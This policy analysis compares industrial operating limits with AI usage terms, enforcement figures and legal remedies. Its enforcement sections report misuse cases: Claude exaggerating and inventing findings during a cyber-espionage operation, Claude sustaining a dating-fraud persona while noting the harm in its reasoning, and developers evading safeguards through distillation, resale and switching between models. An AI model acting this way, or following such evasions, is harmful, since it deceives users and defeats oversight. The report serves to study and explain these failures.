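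The regulator had also made a mistake when it licensed the plant. Its review found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures", a conclusion that, according to the NRC, relied heavily on administrative controls. The regulator had ruled out an accident by assuming that workers would follow the approved procedures.

That assumption removed several other protections. JCO did not have to install an alarm for a chain reaction, and the national disaster plan left the plant out. Some workers at a nearby lumber yard were not told to leave until about 3 p.m., although the accident had begun at about 10:30 a.m. The regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992. After a fire and explosion at another nuclear facility nearby in 1997, the regulator considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because JCO, which was hiding its procedure from the regulator,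 had reported no incidents.

### Texas City: a plant without the limit it needed

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 170-foot (52-metre) distillation tower. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack and formed a cloud of vapour that ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The figures come from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

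BP had never set an operating limit on the level of liquid in the tower, so the workers did not exceed one. They did depart from the written startup procedure, as previous crews had done for years. The procedure was to fill the tower to the middle of the level gauge's range, about 6.5 feet. The gauge could not measure anything above about 9 feet, so a crew that went past that point had no ready way to know how much liquid was in the tower.

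The CSB examined computer records of 19 startups between April 2000 and the day of the accident. The liquid rose above the gauge's range in 15 startups and stayed there for more than an hour in eight. Pressure exceeded the alarm setting of 32 psig in 14 startups. Liquid level and pressure both stayed within range in only one. BP did not investigate any of the 18 startups before the explosion.

The crews overfilled because the level tended to swing during startup, and a level that was too low could damage the furnace. They were much less aware of the danger of a high level, which the procedure didn't explain. Managers also let staff skip or change steps without a hazard analysis, while certifying every year, as OSHA requires, that the procedures were up to date and accurate.

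BP had operating limits for some parts of the unit. The only documented limit for this tower was a maximum pressure of 70 psig, although BP had reduced the maximum allowable pressure to 40 psig in 2003. The surge that opened the relief valves on the day of the explosion reached about 64 psi, which was still within the documented limit. BP also had a computer system meant to alert managers when a unit went outside its limits, but nobody had ever activated its reporting feature.

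The OSHA standard already required the kind of limits that BP had left out. OSHA had inspected the refinery several times before 2005, mostly after deaths, without identifying the likelihood of a catastrophe. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations of the most serious kind, and BP paid a $21 million fine, the largest OSHA had issued until then.

BP's cost-cutting also played a part. It had halved the training department's budget and cut its staff from 28 to eight. CSB wanted companies to review the safety effects of such decisions as they do changes to equipment, and it asked OSHA to require this. By March 2025, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, recipients had satisfied 25 of the investigation's 26 recommendations, and only the request to OSHA remained open.

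### Instructions and equipment

All three operators had a legal duty to work within safe limits, and all three failed in some respect. Because these are well-known failures, we can't use them to judge how often plants comply, and most operators may keep to most of their limits most of the time. But they do show that a legal duty does not guarantee compliance. At Tokaimura and Texas City, people broke rules for years, partly because nobody with the power to stop them was checking.

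Tokaimura comes closest to a comparison of equipment with instructions, because the plant used both. The shape of the columns prevented a chain reaction in the solution they held, even if a worker lost count or wanted to save time. In the tank, only the mass limit prevented one, and the first production run for the new order used nearly seven times the limit.

Texas City had no equipment that would stop the filling automatically. CSB notes that even with a working gauge, BP relied on operators to follow the procedure and act in time. A shutdown triggered by a high level could have cut off the flow, and HSE had recommended such a device after a similar overfilling led to an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body cited by CSB, ranks passive safeguards first, such as keeping less of the hazardous substance on site,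 then active equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, and procedures last.

No device could have kept the number of cracked bricks at Hunterston within the limit of 350. EDF Energy relied on inspections and on the margin between 350 and 700, which was large enough to allow for a bad prediction.

Equipment can also fail. On the day of the Texas City explosion, the level gauge read about 7.9 feet when the liquid was at 158 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. Nine months later, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a startup because a newly installed level transmitter had failed, and flames shot out of two furnaces. Operators have to keep testing the devices they rely on to enforce limits, so surveillance requirements cover safety equipment as well as temperatures and pressures.

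## What do AI usage policies and access terms restrict?

A British nuclear operator can trace each of its limits to a safety case. An AI developer sets its rules in a usage policy, customer contracts, a list of countries it serves, and licences for any models it publishes. Some of these rules are meant to prevent harm and others to protect the developer's business, and developers often mix the two. For example, the "Do Not Abuse Our Platform" section of Anthropic's Usage Policy bans both tricking the model into harmful replies and avoiding payment.

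### Contracts, regions and licences

Most of the best-known models are hosted: they run on computers controlled by the developer or a partner, and customers send requests over the internet. The usage policy for these models is usually part of a contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which businesses accept when they start using its programming interface, incorporate the Usage Policy and the list of supported regions. The business is responsible for all activity under its account. If someone sues Anthropic because the business or its users broke the policy, the business must defend Anthropic and cover the cost. It must also cooperate if Anthropic asks to verify its identity or what it uses Claude for.

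The same contract bans customers from reselling Claude without approval or using it to build a competing product, such as a rival AI model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, similarly bar customers from using its models to write training data, design training tasks or score answers for a model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's. OpenAI's stated reason is that training on its models' output can transfer their capabilities without their safeguards. Companies also need OpenAI's approval to run a service that gives other people direct access to its models.

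Other access terms depend on where a customer is and who owns it. Anthropic doesn't allow its products to be used in China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extends the ban to any company more than 50% owned by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. One of Anthropic's concerns is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a stronger one.

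Customers who prove who they are can sometimes get access to a model with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic offers this through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. A security tester might apply because the normal filters keep blocking legitimate work. As the policy describes them, these programmes change what the filters let through but not what is prohibited.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so it can't cut off users by closing their accounts and has to put any rules in a licence. Some licences contain a full list of prohibited uses, and others restrict who may use the model. According to *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses*, an overview by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Meta's policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union.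 The overview also lists several prominent models, including Mistral 3, GLM-4.6 and the largest Qwen3 models, that come with ordinary software licences (Apache 2.0 or MIT), which contain no rules against harmful use.

### Inside Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Usage Policy has three parts. The first, the Universal Usage Standards, contains prohibitions that apply to everyone, such as the ban on weapons work. It has 15 sections, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

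The second part, the High-risk Use Case Requirements, allows the use of Claude for recommendations in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, hiring and immigration, under certain conditions. If a hospital uses Claude to suggest a change of dose, a qualified person with the authority to change the suggestion must review it before the patient gets it as advice, and the patient must be told that AI produced it. Where the law allows, some decisions that go entirely in a person's favour need no human review, so an insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full, but a human must review a reduced payment.

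The 2026 revision added conditions on hardware that Claude controls by itself, such as a vehicle moving near people or an industrial process. The equipment must have independent limits on speed, force and temperature, and a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. It must stop or hold a safe state if that person steps in or the connection to Anthropic's service drops. These rules resemble a plant's operating limits more than any others in the policy, but Anthropic supplies no figures, so a customer who connects Claude to a hydraulic press has to work out how much force is safe.

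The third part, Additional Use Case Guidelines, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, among other things. It also makes users responsible for the actions of their agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through browsers and other tools. Cornelißen (2026) concludes in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a customer can't escape blame by claiming that the agent acted on its own.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous operation

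The table compares Anthropic's current rules on three dangerous kinds of use with those of OpenAI, Google and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Google's rules come from its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and Moonshot's come from the *Modified MIT License* (2025) for its Kimi K2 model.

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
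| Anthropic | Bans designing, making, acquiring or deploying them, and altering biological agents to change traits such as lethality or transmissibility | Lists eight banned activities, including malware and unauthorised access; allows testing with the system owner's permission | Human review of high-risk recommendations; a person able to stop hazardous equipment; users answer for their agents |
| OpenAI | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including biological ones, in a single line | Bans breaching or damaging another's system, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review |
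| Google | Doesn't name them; bans violence, violent extremism and illegal activity, such as instructions for making illegal substances | Bans content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption of services | Bans unsupervised automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Google's and Anthropic's policies both prohibit using their models to plan a biological attack, but they differ more in borderline cases. Google's wording is general, so the company has to judge whether a question about a virus facilitates violence. It may also make exceptions for scientific work or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Anthropic's wording is more specific and can cover legitimate research. Read literally, its clause on altering biological agents applies to a researcher who weakens a virus to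 make a vaccine, because that changes the virus's virulence. Anthropic's life sciences programme is presumably meant for such researchers.

Moonshot's K2 licence grants use "without restriction", subject to a few conditions. The condition Moonshot added to the standard licence requires commercial services with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2", according to Willison's blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Building a weapon with K2 would be illegal in most countries, but it could be done without breaking Moonshot's terms. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot began asking American hosting companies for commercial agreements, as Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* describes.

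OpenAI recently widened its wording on autonomous operation. Its *Usage policies* (2025) banned automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The new version replaces "decisions" with "actions", which OpenAI defines to include decisions, transactions and submissions. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this change as a clarification. The new wording more plainly covers an agent that sends a payment or files a form.

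A blanket ban can be a poor fit for a general-purpose model. Meta's policy for Llama 2, an earlier open-weight model, forbade any use related to operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery that presented a risk of death or injury, without defining either term. A company that used Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have breached the policy. Anthropic's conditions on hardware would allow this use if the company kept a person in charge and built in independent limits.

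### A survey of 30 developers

The Llama 2 example comes from *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), the main survey of these documents. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Klyman took an existing list of developers and searched each one's terms of service, then its licence, then any other document those made binding. He found policies from 30 developers, 12 of which had published the weights of their main model.

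Klyman read the policies line by line and listed 127 distinct categories of prohibited use. He marked which categories each developer's policy explicitly mentioned, counting only near-identical wording. The counts ranged from 69 for Anthropic to six for the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and child sexual abuse material in 21. Only seven policies mentioned weapons, whereas 22 of the 30 developers prohibited training other models on their model's output or building a competing service.

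Since more policies named misinformation than child abuse, Klyman suggests that some developers may care more about political and reputational risk than about harm or legal liability. The counts are weak evidence for this. All 30 policies ban content that breaks the law, so a developer could leave child abuse material or most weapons work off its list and still forbid it. A policy that spells out few categories can therefore be as strict as one that spells out many.

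Open-weight developers listed slightly more prohibited uses on average than the others, 24.5 against 20, though both groups varied widely. Many open-weight developers reuse standard licences that already contain a long list. Klyman also points out that a developer that can't enforce its rules against individual users loses little by adding more. The average leaves out developers with no policy. Klyman gives seven examples of models released without one, including xAI's Grok-1 and Microsoft's Phi-2.

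Klyman was also concerned about the differences between policies. Amazon's cloud service distributes models from several developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. Amazon would therefore have to enforce several quite different sets of rules. A person who uses three chatbots might break one company's rules by doing something the other two allow.

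Some rules also make it harder to test how well safeguards work. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans attempts to bypass its guardrails without prior authorisation. These bans give the companies grounds to stop attackers, but they also cover independent researchers, whose results could be evidence in a safety case. Klyman cites research that found that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work.

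### What a conversation can reveal

A worker can check that the cap on plutonium cans is met by counting the cans. AI usage rules restrict several different things, and a developer with a complete record of a conversation can check only some of them.

Some rules restrict what a chat can contain. Anthropic bans erotic chats, for instance, and a reader can usually tell whether a chat broke that rule. The 2026 revision also bans "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Anthropic's models. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that the main response will be for Claude to end the conversation, which is possible because the whole breach happens within it.

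Other rules depend on the user's purpose or on someone else's permission. Anthropic allows users to look for weaknesses in a computer system only with the owner's authorisation. An employee testing the company's own server and an attacker probing someone else's might type identical requests. Claude can ask whether the user has permission, but the attacker can lie. The weapons clause raises the same difficulty, since a request for flight-control code may not show whether the code is for a weapon.

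Rules about identity depend on facts that may never come up in conversation. For example, a request to fix a spreadsheet doesn't show that a company in Singapore is 51% owned by one in Shanghai. To enforce the ownership rule, Anthropic needs company records or honest answers from the customer.

Other rules cover what people do with the output. Anthropic can't see whether a doctor reviewed a suggested dose or whether the patient learned that AI was involved. OpenAI's ban on training rival models applies even if someone collects the output during ordinary use, without breaking any rule, and only later supplies it for training.

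Anthropic's policy now allows for some of this uncertainty. Rijo notes that the 2025 version let the company restrict users if it learned that they had broken the rules, while the new version requires only suspicion. The new version also adds a warning to the possible responses.

### How developers change the rules

A developer can rewrite its usage policy without anyone else's approval. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes, but a customer who wants different terms needs Anthropic's signature. In 2026, Anthropic published its new policy on 8 October and put it into force on 12 November, and OpenAI's changes took effect 30 days after it announced them. Anthropic also promises to email customers about changes.

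The rules have become stricter in some areas and looser in others. In June 2024 Anthropic banned producing weapons and dangerous materials in general terms, without mentioning biological weapons, and covered hacking mostly under privacy. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a separate section on cyberattacks after the company found people misusing Claude for them. Anthropic also relaxed its rules on politics. In 2024 it banned all campaigning for candidates and all lobbying. In 2025 it narrowed the ban to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters, and in 2026, according to Rijo, it dropped the blanket ban on personalised targeting.

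OpenAI's usage policy changelog has 14 entries since February 2021. Early on, OpenAI required developers to submit applications for review and wait for approval. In October 2022 it let them go ahead without waiting, and two weeks later it stopped requiring registration and said it would monitor for violations instead. In 2026 it brought back prior approval for a few cases, such as national security work and services that pass on access to its models. The changelog can omit changes. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line banning "military and warfare" uses, as Klyman notes, but the entry for that month mentions only clearer wording and more specific guidance.

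Google has changed its policy less often. It published a version in March 2023 and rewrote it in December 2024. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the rewrite as a simplification that added no new policies.

Developers explain some of their changes, but there is no equivalent of the Bases, the volume in which an American reactor operator keeps the reasons for each limit. Anthropic linked its new section on deceptive campaigns to cases in which state media and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. When it loosened its political rules in 2025, it said users had found the old ones too restrictive for policy research and civic education. Its announcement contained no estimate of how much more election-related misuse the change might allow.

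## How well do AI developers detect and stop breaches of their terms?

AI developers catch many breaches of their terms. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. But a count of bans doesn't show how many breaches the company missed, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes an estimate of missed breaches alongside its counts. Most of what outsiders know about serious misuse comes from cases the developers chose to describe.

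### From a refusal to a police report

Developers train hosted models to refuse harmful requests. When a model does refuse, it does so before the user has received anything. Separate software screens what users send and what the model writes back, and it can block a reply immediately or flag the account for human review. If the reviewers conclude that the user broke the rules, the developer can suspend the account and may share what it knows with the police, victims or other companies. Developers also learn of some breaches through complaints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as the second pillar of the company's enforcement, alongside its own detection systems.

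OpenAI follows most of these steps when it handles child abuse images. It compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. It also runs a classifier, a model trained to recognise such material, from the child-safety organisation Thorn. A match lets OpenAI stop ChatGPT from complying with the request. OpenAI then bans the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States.

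Refusals and blocks act before the model helps anyone. Review, suspension and reporting usually come afterwards, but they can still come before the harm. Someone who asks a model about building a weapon may need months to build it, which gives even a slow reviewer time to act. If the model itself is breaking into a company's network, the harm happens during the session, so a suspension the next day can only limit it.

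Having time to act does not guarantee that a developer will prevent harm. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in British Columbia, and staff reviewed it. According to a letter to Canada's minister for AI from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy (O’Leary, 2026), OpenAI banned the account for breaking the usage policy but did not tell the police, because it saw no sign of "credible and imminent planning". The following February the user, who was 18, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

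OpenAI had detected the breach, reviewed it and closed the account eight months before the attack. O'Leary did not say what the user had written. Nobody can know whether calling the police would have prevented the attack. The German broadcaster DW quoted chief executive Sam Altman as "deeply sorry" that the company had not called them. OpenAI has since made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account to the police.

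Closing an account removes only whatever danger depended on it, whereas taking a can that exceeds the limit out of a glovebox ends the danger.

### What the published counts leave out

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months. It reported banning 690,000 accounts from January to June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million from July to December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The latest figure is nearly eight times the previous one and works out at about 63,000 bans a day.

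The increase may reflect more rule-breaking, better detection by Anthropic, or more users. The counts may also cover different things. In August 2025 Anthropic described its bans as enforcement of the Usage Policy, but by January 2026 its description also included the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. A ban for writing malware and a ban for living in an unsupported country may therefore count equally in one total. One operator can also hold thousands of accounts, so the 11.4 million accounts could belong to far fewer people.

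A narrower dataset suggests that most bans have little to do with the most dangerous uses. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It may have banned others for the same reason, but it banned more than two million accounts in 2025 for all reasons.

Appeal figures measure the opposite error, banning people who did nothing wrong. Users filed 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans. That is about 3% of appeals, much the same as in the first half of the year, and roughly one ban in 850. Anthropic may therefore ban few people by mistake, though some wrongly banned users probably never appeal, and somebody who runs thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal any one ban.

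The child-safety figures illustrate how much a count depends on the detection method. Anthropic reported 613 items to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first period, it described matching uploads against known images. For the second, it also mentioned classifiers, which can detect uncatalogued images. If the classifiers account for most of the increase, Anthropic had previously been missing most of this material.

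OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose from 75,027 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI cautions that it may file several reports about one user or one image, so these totals do not show how many offenders there were. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which has the latest total, also gives the number of government requests for user data, including 146 for the content of conversations, but not the number of banned accounts.

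An engineer who wanted to use any of this in a safety case would need to know what share of breaches the developer detects and how long a breach lasts before anyone detects it. The published totals don't include either figure. A developer could estimate the share by planting test breaches and counting how many its systems caught, much as plant staff test an alarm by feeding it a false high reading. Developers may well do this internally, but without the results an outsider can't tell a developer that catches nine breaches in ten from one that catches one in ten, because both could publish the same number of bans.

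### How long misuse lasts before anyone stops it

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results.

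The group was able to use Claude in the operation even though Claude had been trained to avoid this kind of work. The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier.

Anthropic does not say when the group started, so the delay before detection is unknown. Even a short delay would have mattered, because in one example the theft of a company's database took two to six hours of Claude's work and five to 20 minutes of the human operator's. ONR bases how often a plant checks a quantity on how fast that quantity can change. By that reasoning, a developer would have to monitor for this kind of attack more or less continuously.

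Attacks had not slowed down by 2026. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers a series of break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. One breach of a software company took only hours from first access to bulk theft. The attackers also stole access keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to an AI service, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The customer who had accepted Anthropic's terms for that key was one of the victims. Anthropic has published few durations for this sort of misuse, and this one measures how long the attacker used the key, which may not be how long Anthropic took to notice.

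Some breaches are hard to see even for someone reading the conversations. An app studio based in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps that claimed to be fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. Claude stayed in character almost every time in a sample that Anthropic reviewed. The fraud was invisible inside any single conversation because the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app. In a few conversations, including some with users who had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude touched on the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway.

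The dating case suggests that developers need to look at payments, network addresses and usage volume across accounts, as well as at what people type. Anthropic and OpenAI both have investigators who do this. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

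Investigators work on a small number of cases, and Anthropic states that the ones it publishes are the most notable it has found, not typical ones. Apart from one company copying its models, none of the cases in the September report involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic points to the stronger safeguards on those models, which may well be the reason. But its report can only include misuse it detected, and skilled users of the strongest models might be harder to detect.

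Anthropic deliberately left a gap in its screening for biological misuse. Its classifier is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and it largely let through two groups of researchers who were redesigning toxins under state-supported programmes. Their stated aims were mostly medical, and Anthropic concedes that a classifier cannot reliably tell what an expert intends to do with such research. The company banned the accounts in May 2026 because the researchers were in a region where it doesn't offer Claude.

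So a rule about location gave Anthropic grounds to act where the ban on weapons did not clearly apply. This is an advantage of access terms, since a company can sometimes tell where a user is even when it cannot tell why they are asking. But the rule had not kept the researchers out. Anthropic later searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have been used to cause harm, and Anthropic says that the state-linked users behind significant research of that kind routinely evade its access controls.

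### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

The bans on use from China and on unapproved resale both depend on Anthropic knowing who is behind an account. Resellers hide this by opening accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or by using stolen access keys, and then sell the access to people who could not get it themselves.

Some of the buyers are rival AI developers. Anthropic reports that since February 2026 it has disrupted distillation campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese developers, and it has published the scale of five of them.

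| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. If they are right, large companies broke its terms for weeks at a time and on a scale that is hard to overlook. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Bans on that scale must hinder the other side somewhat, but this one did not end the campaign.

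Resale also separates the person who uses the model from the person who accepted the rules. Anthropic found that one account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic could ban the account, but it had no direct relationship with the customers.

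In another case, according to Anthropic, Moonshot AI secretly forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi model to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, so the customers did not know they were using Claude. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, used the service to analyse video of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic's policy was supposed to bind this customer too, but the customer had no reason to have read it.

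The Zhipu campaign comes closest to a comparison of rules and technical safeguards. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, but gave up when the model's extra cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to a competitor's model, because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. Both Claude models had the same contract and list of supported regions, so the terms cannot explain why Zhipu abandoned one and kept using the other. Fable's safeguards didn't stop Zhipu altogether, since it could switch to models with weaker safeguards.

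Anthropic can now require account holders to prove their identity when an account shows signs of resale or of a user in an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

Criminals use the same resellers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as attributing attackers' lower costs to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the programming interface through which software reaches a hosted model. Developers' terms are hardest to enforce on people who use open models or illegal resellers.

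### Open-weight models

Most of the enforcement chain is missing for open-weight models. The developer can still train the model to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. Nobody screens conversations or suspends users unless the user goes through a hosting company that does so. Otherwise, the developer has only the licence to rely on, if it contains any rules about use.

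In the best-known breach of such a licence, Chinese researchers, including some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a chatbot for military use, Reuters reported in November 2024. Meta's policy prohibited military uses, and the company said this one was unauthorised. The evidence came from the researchers' own academic papers. Meta had no account to close, and the breach might never have been discovered if the researchers had not published.

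Several prominent open-weight models released since then, including Kimi K2, have no rules on harmful use. Where a licence does contain such rules, they probably still influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they can hardly influence the attackers the NCSC has in mind, who are already committing crimes.

The organisation under attack is therefore best placed to notice the attack. Martin reports that the NCSC considers current hacking software noisy and so easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier. The agency added that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. These defences work equally well whichever model the attacker has, and they do not depend on the developer's licence.

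Breaches on hosted models can also add to the open-weight problem. Anthropic says that Alibaba used transcripts from Claude to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained in this way. Alibaba has published the weights of earlier Qwen models. If a developer publishes the weights of a model distilled from Claude, some of Claude's abilities become available to people whom neither that developer nor Anthropic can ban.

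### Grok's images of real people

In all of these cases the developer struggled to find out what users were doing. At the start of 2026, however, xAI could see the misuse in public posts on X, the social network owned by the same group. Users asked xAI's chatbot Grok, which has an account there, to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses, and Grok publicly posted the results.

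xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. A photograph altered to put a woman in a bikini might not count as pornographic, so some of the images may have been within the letter of the policy. Many were plainly not.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised. That implies about 3 million sexualised images in all, or around 190 a minute. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* put the number that showed children at about 23,000.

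The estimate has weaknesses. The group used an AI tool to classify the images and did not look at the prompts, so the total includes pictures that Grok generated from text alone as well as altered photographs of real people. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Even if both figures are several times too high, the policy failed to prevent a huge number of these images.

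Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, which Engadget said turned the problem into a premium feature. On 14 January X announced technical restrictions to stop Grok editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", as quoted in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. X also blocked the creation of such images where they are illegal.

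The first fix was incomplete. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, noted reports that the changes covered Grok's public posts on X but not the separate Grok assistant, and that on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. Ofcom welcomed the measures the same day but kept its investigation open. In October it was still warning X, this time about illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

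Better detection would have made little difference in the Grok case, since the images were public and the same group owned the model and the site they appeared on. xAI had written its rule for users, although xAI itself controlled whether Grok would make the images. Simmons & Simmons expected Ofcom to ask why the company had not built in the limits from the beginning. ONR asks a nuclear licensee much the same question when it has left out a safeguard. xAI would find it awkward to answer that the safeguard was impracticable, because X announced one nine days after Ofcom first contacted it.

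## What legal force do AI usage terms have?

A developer can close the account of a user who breaks its terms, and in principle it can also sue. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that suing would achieve much. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or an injunction (a court order to stop). Henderson and Lemley thought this was probably because the terms might not be enforceable.

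Most software licences are powerful because the seller owns the copyright in the program. Anyone who copies it without permission infringes that copyright, even if they never dealt with the seller. American copyright protects the work of human authors, so it generally doesn't cover what a model writes by itself. Henderson and Lemley think it probably doesn't cover a model's weights either, since a court could see them as purely functional. If they are right, the licence on an open-weight model gives people permission they may not need.

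A developer can still rely on contract law, which doesn't require ownership. American courts have generally enforced terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree". But a contract binds only the people who made it. Someone who gets a model's weights from another user, or trains a model on chatbot answers posted online, may never have agreed to the terms.

Federal copyright law can also override state contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X Corp against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts from X, on this reasoning. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worse in court than rules against harmful use. That seems plausible, because a ban on helping with a weapon looks much less like a copyright.

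Even a valid contract claim might not be worth much to the AI provider, because damages for breach normally cover the suing party's own loss. If a customer uses a model to write malware and attacks a hospital with it, the hospital suffers most of the harm, but it has no contract with the customer.

The main American computer-misuse statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who get into a computer system without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not break it by searching a database he was entitled to use, even though he did it for a bribe. By the same logic, a paying customer who asks a model for forbidden help probably doesn't break it either. Henderson and Lemley think that this statute and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, give developers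 only limited help.

They don't think courts should fill all these gaps, because the terms can deter honest research and restrict competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid, and they accept that developers would then have fewer tools against misuse.

### Microsoft's suit against sellers of access

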